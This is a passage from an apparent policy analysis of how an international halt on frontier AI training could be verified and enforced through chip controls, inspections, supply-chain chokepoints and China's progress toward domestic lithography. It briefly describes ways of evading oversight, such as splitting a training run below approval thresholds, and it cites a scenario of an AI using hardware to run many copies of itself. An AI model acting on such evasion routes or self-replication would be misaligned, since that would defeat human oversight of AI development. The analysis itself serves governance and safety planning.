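The mechanisms that would help a treaty most are still research projects. They include tamper-resistant counters that record how many operations a chip has performed, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Nvidia's H100 has a secure mode that can verify what software it is running, but this does not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four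 years to develop on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Governments can impose such controls only while a few firms dominate chipmaking, and Ansari warns that this dominance might not last much longer than the development work. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more hopeful about a simpler form of licensing, which manufacturers could add to existing chips through a software update within a year, though they concede that a well-resourced operator could tamper with it.

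Until such controls are ready, inspectors can make up for much of what the technology lacks if countries let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways. Inspectors could take a sample of the work a data centre claims to have done and rerun it on computers that both sides trust, although building such a trusted facility would be hard. They could also restrict the cables between groups of chips. In training, chips must exchange large updates to the model, while a chip answering questions sends out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could therefore run a model but would be of little use in a large training run.

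Better methods of distributed training weaken the second approach. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold, and they doubt that limits on connections will stay useful for long. Splitting up a run can also hide it. Ansari reports a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an older model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory be disguised as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Under MIRI's draft, none of these runs would be large enough to need approval.

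A monitored halt that began soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and cameras inside data centres, and on operators switching off whatever the inspectors could not verify. This is feasible for large sites, but it requires far more access than the United States and China now give each other. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

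### The hardware overhang objection

Some critics argue that capping training while factories keep making chips would postpone the danger and then make it worse. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) illustrates the concern with a five-year ban on AI progress. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can train far larger models as soon as it ends, and capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. The unused capacity is called an "overhang". A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that if Nvidia released three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, the same money would then buy 64 times as much computing.

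How much this matters depends on whether developers would catch up after the ban with where they would have been anyway or only resume their earlier rate of progress, a question raised in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. Even if they caught up completely, the world would have gained the years in between, though it would then have to cope with several years of progress in a short time. An overhang could thus make a halt less useful than it looks without making it harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who raise the objection often don't make clear whether they mean that a halt would be less useful or that it would be harmful.

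Heninger looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and concluded that there were none. A commenter on Heninger's post proposed the navies between the world wars, when a treaty limited the size of warships. Tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. This is only partly reassuring, because few technologies have had their main input improve so quickly while a rule stopped people from using it.

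Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 as a reason to move fast. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that moving fast would not guarantee gradual progress either. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might design algorithms and chips efficient enough to run a thousand more like it. If it needed that hardware for training, the same chips could run many copies of it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware.

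Halting chip production would avoid most of the overhang, because it comes mostly from chips accumulating while training is capped. In Gan's model, a two-year cap on training would end with 16 times as much hardware as it began with. If chip production also stopped, there would be no more hardware at the end than at the start, and probably less, because old chips fail. Governments would also have to restrict research, or developers could save up better algorithms and use them when the cap ended. MIRI's draft limits research on both algorithms and chips, but its cap on chip production is optional, so the size of the overhang would depend on how the United States and China used that clause.

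Finke suggests raising the training limit in steps so that developers can bring the accumulated chips into use gradually. That works only if the agreement ends as planned. A country that breaks out of it can use all its chips at once. A cap on production would leave that country with fewer chips, which would both reduce the overhang and lengthen the breakout time.

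## How concentrated each link is, and what new factories change

A cap on chip production works only if nobody can replace the firms that obey it. The three monopolies on PauseAI's list, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, differ greatly in how easily they could be replaced. Only ASML sells EUV machines, but several companies design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. New factories in the United States and Japan are also changing which governments have authority over each step.

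### A test for chokepoints

Five questions help to tell a real chokepoint from a firm that is merely large:

- How many firms supply the part or service?
- How much of the world's output comes from the largest, and could the others make enough for frontier AI?
- How long would it take to replace the missing supply?
- Can chipmakers or AI developers use something else in the meantime?
- Which governments can give the suppliers orders?

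The table gives the answers for late 2026, using 2025 data where nothing newer exists. The replacement times are rough judgements based on how long similar projects have taken, and they assume a newcomer can buy whatever equipment it wants.

| Link | Suppliers | Largest share | Time to replace | Substitutes | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiss optics for EUV | 1 | All | Over a decade | None for EUV | Germany |
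| ASML's EUV machines | 1 | All | Over a decade | DUV machines, with slower and costlier production | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC, about 90% | 4–5 years for a new site | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign | Taiwan, US, South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC for nearly all leading AI chips | TSMC, 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by end of 2026 | 2–4 years | Intel's and Samsung's own methods | Taiwan |
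| HBM | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The two South Korean firms, about four-fifths | About 4 years | Slower memory, or memory on the chip itself | South Korea, US |
| Chip design | At least 4 in the US, plus Huawei | Nvidia, 59% of packaging and 69% of HBM in 2025 | Months, because rival designs already exist | Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips | US, China |

Zeiss and ASML are the hardest to replace. ASML delivered its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not begin volume production with EUV until 2019. Although a competitor would know the technology works, it would still have to develop both the machine and the mirrors. But a ban on new machines would leave the installed ones running.

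A factory with EUV machines also needs equipment from other countries. Lin gives market shares from about 2021, when two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. American firms, led by Applied Materials, made 90% of the tools for rapid heat treatment, which several stages of production require. Even without Dutch help, Japan or the United States could therefore prevent most new leading-edge factories from opening.

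Closing TSMC's packaging lines would work much faster. In the methodology for its component data, Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes on sale about eight weeks after packaging begins, so newly finished chips would stop reaching the market in roughly two months. Companies could still sell their existing stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites.

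The three HBM makers can replace one another to some extent. Micron's HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025, a little over a fifth of the world market, which Epoch AI estimates was $8–9.5 billion a quarter at the time. The South Korean government has authority over the firms that make nearly all the rest. If only South Korea stopped production, Micron could keep a reduced supply going but could not fill the gap for years. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so those two governments have some influence as well.

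### Chip design is the weakest link to rely on

Nvidia is by far the largest buyer of AI chip components, but the other three big American designers, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used about 28% of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025. Google used around 13%, AMD about 9% and Amazon most of the rest. Amazon received over a million of its Trainium2 chips that year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google about 440,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026.

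If governments shut down only Nvidia, the output of AI chips would fall by more than half, and TSMC would have a lot of idle packaging capacity to sell. Its other AI chip customers already have finished designs, so they could order more of the same chips and receive them within months. Blackwell needs a more complicated version of CoWoS than TPUs and Trainium do, so the packaging lines are not fully interchangeable. This would slow the switch, but probably not by much.

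The number of companies that could design AI chips is also growing. Broadcom helps Google turn its designs into products, and Marvell and Alchip have supported Amazon, so a company can enter the market without employing tens of thousands of engineers. In October 2026 the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu ran a headline saying that Anthropic was adding a 2-nanometre chip from Samsung.

The United States could also restrict chip designers by cutting off licences and software updates. According to Lin, American firms have 96% of the market for chip-design software and supply 52% of core intellectual property, the ready-made circuit blocks that designers license. Britain's Arm supplies another 43%. A cutoff would hurt a new designer, but anyone who already has the software could keep using it.

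All four American designers depend on TSMC, so an order to TSMC affects them all, while an order to Nvidia affects only Nvidia. Nvidia matters more in a monitored halt, because its engineers would have to build location checks or operation counters into the most widely used chips, though the other designers would have to do the same for theirs.

### AI uses most of the packaging and memory but few of the wafers

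Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% the year before, and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. It puts their share of leading-edge logic wafers, those made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes, at only about 10%. The other wafers went into phones, personal computers, networking equipment and other products. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four designers combined.

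In other publications, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of packaging at "over 90%" (its analysis of chips produced in 2025) and 80–85% (the announcement of its components explorer). Both figures are consistent with the quarterly estimates because they cover different months. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, when packaging was the main bottleneck. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share was 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters, which is the period the 80–85% figure describes.

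The "over 90%" analysis allows for the eight weeks between packaging and sale, so it counts capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, which includes more of the shortage than the calendar year does. Weighting the quarterly shares by capacity over roughly those months gives about 89%, compared with 87% for the calendar year. Different assumptions about unfinished chips in inventory probably explain the remaining gap. Epoch AI's estimates for logic wafers range from 10% to 12%, partly because it has used different delays between making a wafer and selling the chip.

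A government that wants to stop AI chips with little harm to other products should therefore look at packaging and HBM first. Phone processors use other kinds of packaging and ordinary memory. Epoch AI thinks the CoWoS capacity not used by the four designers it tracks was partly idle and partly went to other AI chips, so the harm to other industries might be even smaller than the percentages indicate. But some scientific supercomputers use the same chips and would lose their supply.

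Restricting HBM might help buyers of phones and laptops, because manufacturers can switch much of the factory space they use for HBM to the ordinary memory in those devices. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of the call. More ordinary memory should bring some of those prices down. Inspectors would have to monitor the plants where manufacturers stack HBM, but could skip most other memory plants.

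Closing leading-edge factories would do far more damage. At 2025 shares, about nine in ten of the wafers that TSMC and its competitors stopped making would have gone into products other than the four designers' AI chips. That proportion is probably falling. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process, which many phones use, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of leading-edge capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%. But high-performance computing includes ordinary server processors and networking chips, and revenue share is not the same as wafer share, so AI's share of wafers must be well below 68%.

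The same data weakens the usual claim about TSMC's dominance. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity at around 90% (range 85–95%). Its figures imply that the world made about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, of which Samsung, Intel and any others made roughly 380,000, about as many as the four AI chip designers used. If TSMC's wafer factories had closed, its competitors would in principle have had enough capacity to make all of that year's AI chips. In practice, they would have had to drop their existing customers, and Nvidia would have needed a year or more to adapt its designs to another factory, probably with more defective chips at first. Closing TSMC's factories would therefore delay AI chip production, but a lasting halt would have to include Samsung and Intel.

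Packaging has no comparable reserve. Intel and Samsung have their own methods, but Wei told investors that he did not think anyone else could yet mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's, which are five times the maximum size of a single die. Although Wei has an interest in saying so, buyers waited for TSMC during the shortage of early 2025, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

A ban on packaging and HBM would have one important gap. The American company Cerebras makes AI chips the size of a whole wafer, which keep their data on the chip and need no HBM. Its third-generation chip holds 44 gigabytes, compared with 288 for a single Nvidia B300, so large models need additional memory outside the chip. Such designs are a poor substitute today, but they would attract much more investment if they were the only legal or available way to build an AI chip. Inspectors would have to look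 for them in the leading-edge factories that a packaging ban leaves open.

### New factories for logic chips

TSMC is building more factories than ever before. Wei said in October that the company would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. Samsung, Intel, the Japanese company Rapidus and Elon Musk's Terafab project are also adding capacity. The table lists the main sites, all of which use or plan to use ASML's EUV machines. A dash means no reliable output figure is available.

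| Factory | Process | Volume production | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | 10,000–30,000, unconfirmed |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | 50,000, unconfirmed target |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | By the end of the decade | – |
| TSMC Tainan, two new factories | 3 nm | First half of 2027; first half of 2028 | – |
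| TSMC Japan, second | 3 nm | 2028 | – |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Planned in 2025 for 2026 | – |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, roughly 2 nm | Since late 2025 | – |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Planned for 2027 | – |
| Terafab, Texas | Intel 14A | Late 2028 target | – |

Arizona is the most advanced of TSMC's sites outside Taiwan. TSMC began building a fifth factory there on 4 December 2026 but has not said when it will open, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes a plan for 12 facilities costing $265 billion. Once they are complete, Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, and almost all the rest would be in Taiwan.

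New factories take years to start producing chips. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and reached volume production more than four years later. It finished the building for the second in 2025, but needs about two more years to reach volume production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* explains that technicians must stabilise temperature, pressure and humidity, then spend months installing the first machines and getting them to work together. The article forecasts only limited output in 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third factory is due to receive its equipment in September 2027.

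Figures for volume are harder to find. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, a page that compiles press reports, gives a target of 50,000 wafers a month for the second factory, 30,000 of them at 3 nanometres. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, the 3-nanometre lines alone would make 360,000 wafers a year, almost as many leading-edge wafers as the four American AI chip designers used in 2025. AI companies will want many more by 2028, and Apple and other customers will take some of the output. Even so, one factory in Phoenix could supply the logic dies for a large AI industry.

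In April 2025 Taiwan's parliament passed a law that bars TSMC from exporting its most advanced process and requires government approval for its foreign projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. The export ban does little to keep AI chip production out of Arizona, because AI chips usually do not use the newest process. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a version of the 5-nanometre generation, while TSMC was already mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan by the end of 2025. The approval requirement matters more, because it gives the Taiwanese government some say over TSMC's future American factories, though no power to close existing ones.

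Europe is not getting a comparable site. TSMC and its partners are building a factory in Dresden, but it will use 12- to 28-nanometre processes, which are too old for frontier AI chips. Intel makes processors with EUV in Ireland, but it has also cancelled factories in three countries and then run short of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*).

TSMC's factories abroad belong to the same company, so one management could still carry out an order to stop. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would need separate orders, and any that did not receive one could take over TSMC's customers. Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make chips for Tesla, and Musk said Samsung's factory in Taylor would make them. Rapidus, which the Japanese government supports, is using technology from IBM and has not yet mass-produced chips.

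Intel is the most important American alternative to TSMC. It is installing equipment in another Arizona factory, Fab 62, and plans to use ASML's newest machines in high-volume manufacturing in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. These machines, called High-NA EUV, print finer patterns than earlier ones. Intel had begun making chips with them by July 2026, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Intel starts using ASML’s High NA EUV technology to produce chips*. TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030. The more Intel succeeds with High-NA, the less the world will depend on TSMC, but it will depend on ASML just as much as before.

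### A factory run by an AI company

Terafab would change the supply chain more than any other project in the table. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) reports that Musk announced it to supply Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, with an initial investment of $16.8 billion. According to *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), the Texas site is to make, package and test logic chips and memory in one place. Today those steps take place in different countries. Musk's team would build and run the site with a licence for Intel's 14A process.

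TSMC has also discussed using some of the capacity. It will not license its technology, and Wei told investors that TSMC would have to operate any factory it took part in. That condition is hard to reconcile with Musk's team running the site. The talks had produced no agreement by October.

The schedule looks optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* gives a target of volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, which it calls "highly aspirational". Its *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* says the machine should arrive by then but might sit idle while construction continues. TSMC, with decades of experience, needs about two years to go from a finished building in Arizona to volume production. A new team that also wants to make memory and package chips will probably need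 longer.

Terafab has reportedly begun ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, so it would still depend on the Netherlands and Japan for its machines. But if it worked as planned, the United States would have a site that could turn wafers into finished AI chips without Taiwanese packaging or South Korean memory. An AI developer would also own a factory that the government would have to close or inspect under a halt.

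### New packaging and memory plants

Wafers made in Arizona still have to be packaged before they become AI chips, and for now CoWoS packaging remains in Taiwan. GeekRadar reports that TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not said which chips the plant will handle or when. The American company Amkor, which has an agreement to do packaging work for TSMC, broke ground on another packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production there in early 2028.

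A company that already knows how to package chips can expand its capacity quickly. TSMC could process 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. Epoch AI uses estimates of 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026. If Arizona opened with a tenth of that, it would have about two-thirds of the capacity that all of TSMC had in late 2023. A halt that relied on closing packaging lines would be considerably easier to impose before the American plants open.

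Memory makers are expanding more slowly than their customers want. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three were effectively sold out and that it expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines in them. Those machines come from ASML, so memory makers depend on it too, at least for their newer products.

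In 2024, SK Hynix announced an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, with production planned for 2028. The plant would stack memory dies that still come from South Korea. Micron plans to start producing memory wafers in Idaho in 2027, which could eventually give the United States its own source. SK Hynix and Samsung are also adding capacity at home, so South Korea's share is unlikely to fall much before the end of the decade.

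### Who could refuse a halt

Closing a single step stops chip production only if governments close it everywhere. A second source of wafers would not prevent a halt if all the wafers still went to Taiwan for packaging. The most useful step to close is the one that requires the fewest governments to agree.

At present, Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of AI chips within months by closing TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines, even if the Arizona factories kept making wafers. If Taiwan refused, other governments would have to stop the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. That would require South Korea and the United States to take part, and in practice Japan and Taiwan too if Micron's plants there kept running. The United States could also forbid its own companies to order chips, but foreign designers could then use the capacity.

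When the American packaging plants open, stopping production will require both Taiwan and the United States to agree, whereas Taiwan could previously do it alone. This would make a halt easier if Washington supported it, because American inspectors would have legal authority over the new plants and Washington would no longer have to persuade Taipei to give up all the income. A halt that Washington opposed would become much harder, because pressure on Taiwan could no longer cut off American AI companies.

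Japan's position changes less. TSMC's second factory there and the Rapidus plant could keep making wafers during a halt, but the wafers would have to be packaged abroad unless Japan built its own packaging plants. Japan already has more influence through its equipment makers than it would gain from either factory.

This expansion does not reduce the power of the Netherlands and Germany to prevent the next round of factories from opening, because every new leading-edge factory needs ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors. TSMC's chief financial officer said in October that chipmaking equipment was in short supply. But each machine ASML delivers before an export ban adds capacity that would keep running after it. A ban in 2026 would come before the second Arizona factory, the second Japanese one and Terafab have all their equipment. By 2029 most of those machines could be in place, and stopping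 them would require the consent of the countries where they are installed or a way to deny them parts and repairs.

More factories also mean more inspections, but still a manageable number. Barnett and colleagues counted dozens of advanced factories when they assessed a production moratorium in 2025, and TSMC plans to add fewer than twenty. A leading-edge factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so inspectors will know about each one long before it makes a chip. Outside China, the difficulty is getting a few more governments to agree.

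## How soon China could make frontier chips on its own

Closing ASML, TSMC or the South Korean memory plants would not stop frontier AI development in a country that had its own replacements, and China is trying harder than any other country to build them. Most of the debate over export controls is about when China could match the output of American chip designers and their suppliers, which will take a long time. A halt could fail much earlier, as soon as China could train one dangerous model without foreign help.

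To match the leaders, China would need factories that print as finely as TSMC's, far more high-bandwidth memory, and lithography machines of its own.

### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips on immersion DUV machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. One exposure prints features of the 28-nanometre class, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). To reach the 7-nanometre class, SMIC uses multiple exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so a factory finishes fewer wafers. The exposures also have to line up almost perfectly, and small errors add up, so more dies fail.

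*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield on its 7-nanometre process below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yields are lowest for large dies. Epoch AI gives the example of a factory where 70% of phone processors, each 137 square millimetres, work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same arithmetic, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and about 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to raise yields, since it now relies mostly on SMIC, whereas many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC through an intermediary.

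SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

But frontier training does not strictly require EUV. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with repeated DUV exposures, as the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* recounts. Nvidia's A100, on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, is also a 7-nanometre chip.

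SMIC also seems to have enough capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them work, which is enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. Making 250,000 chips would therefore take about 10,000 wafers, or five days of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity in 2026. Packaging losses would raise that somewhat, and SMIC has other customers, but the supply of logic dies clearly isn't what limits Huawei today.

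### Memory is the bottleneck

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks abroad, many from Samsung, before American export controls took effect in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The main domestic replacement is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts it three to four years behind the world leaders. CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model uses industry estimates that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The model assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much. CXMT has enough money and customers. *The DeepSeek Leak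 and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that its shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a $7 billion supply agreement.

In the meantime, Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT uses HBM and can move 4 terabytes of data per second. The 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in volume, and it moves only 1.6 terabytes per second. It processes prompts well but is poorly suited to work that constantly moves data in and out of memory.

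### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Because memory is the bottleneck, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, for Nvidia. The chip counts in the table are Epoch AI's. The last column shows those counts multiplied by each chip's rated speed, and its total is slightly lower than Epoch AI's because of rounding.

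| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The mix is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls the smuggling figures speculative. The total number of chips is more certain because it agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would make only 6% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

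Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. This assumes that CXMT expands on schedule and that Huawei gets 65–75% of CXMT's HBM. Even at the extremes of the range, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's.

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China makes for Huawei, but by 2028 it has only 11 times as much. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips go from getting 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's chips to getting about nine times as much. More memory alone would therefore not let Huawei catch up.

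In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire reached a similar result by a simpler method, multiplying assumed numbers of chips by the performance listed in the companies' published roadmaps. McGuire supports export controls, but included a case chosen to favour Huawei, with two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even in that case, Huawei's computing output would be about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

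These figures leave out some of China's output. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of domestic AI computing to Huawei, which would put the country's total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips that year, though it also depends on SMIC. The 1% forecast also leaves out chips with slower memory. The table suggests that if China had lost all foreign memory at the start of 2026, Huawei could still have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them in chips poorly suited to training.

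### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC and CXMT still depend on imported lithography machines. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, but export controls have kept it from importing any EUV machines.

China has just begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from China's leading lithography start-ups. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC and CXMT among the first customers. ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026. The Chinese machines still need testing, and some critical parts come from Japan. JP Morgan analysts noted that a handful of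 machines is little evidence of whether the design can run reliably for thousands of wafers.

EUV is much further off. A government project in Shenzhen, with Huawei coordinating many of the companies and institutes involved, completed a prototype in early 2025. It generates EUV light but has made no working chips, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The builders used parts from older ASML machines, StratNews Global reports. They have struggled most with precision optics, which Zeiss makes for ASML, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Beijing wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

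In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source that produces just over 15 watts. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). The coating on a wafer needs a certain dose of light, so with the same optics and coating, an exposure that takes one second at 250 watts would take about 17 seconds at 15 watts. A factory repeats such exposures many times on every wafer.

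Langdao's source turns a little over 2% of a 1,000-watt laser's power into EUV light. At 2%, reaching 250 watts would take a laser of about 12,500 watts and equipment that can withstand it. The prototype can run for 100 hours straight, also far short of what a chip factory needs. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

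Staff at the company's exhibition stand said it expects to mass-produce the light source in three to five years, according to 华尔街见闻's *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%*. A working machine also needs the mirrors and the mechanism that positions the wafer. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn said that China had claimed to have a DUV machine a few years earlier, but there was still no word of its use in mass production.

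### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. A machine that prints a few working chips may come ten years or more before one that a factory can use profitably, as happened with ASML's EUV machines.

| Forecast | Domestic DUV | Domestic EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project | – | Working chips by 2030 |
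| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production between 2028 and 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | – | After 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre production around 2035 | Large-scale 5-nanometre production in the late 2030s or later |

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history, using two methods. The first matches China's best machine to a similar old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took from there. The Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020. Adding those 12 to 14 years to 2025 gives 2037–2039. The second method counts from the start of serious development and gives 2038–2044. For DUV machines that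 can make 7-nanometre chips in quantity, the first method gives 2033–2036 and the second gives 2032–2038.

There are good reasons to expect China to develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. It knows which approach works, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light from xenon. People in the Shenzhen project said its prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. China's main state chip fund plans to invest $48 billion in its current phase and explicitly targets lithography. AI could also speed up the work by helping to write the millions of lines of code an EUV machine runs on and by improving simulations, which would replace some experiments. ASML had no comparable help, and AI systems have improved considerably since the forecast came out.

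Other considerations point to later dates. ASML could rely on suppliers such as Zeiss that already led the world, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university research. Even for older types of DUV lithography, Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings the country uses. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to use domestic machines in production, so the toolmakers have had little chance to find and fix faults.

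The AI Futures Project's forecast is for machines that can make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale. Aishengna's first five machines still need testing and do not meet that standard, although ChinaTechNews.com presented them as an embarrassment for the forecast, which was then about a month old. They do make the early end of the forecast's range more believable. UBS's range is earlier still, but it is for high-volume production of the machines and does not cover 7-nanometre chips. It seems most reasonable to expect useful numbers of domestic DUV machines around 2030 and commercial EUV in the second half of the 2030s, with early surprises more likely than late ones because of AI.

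### When China could match the United States

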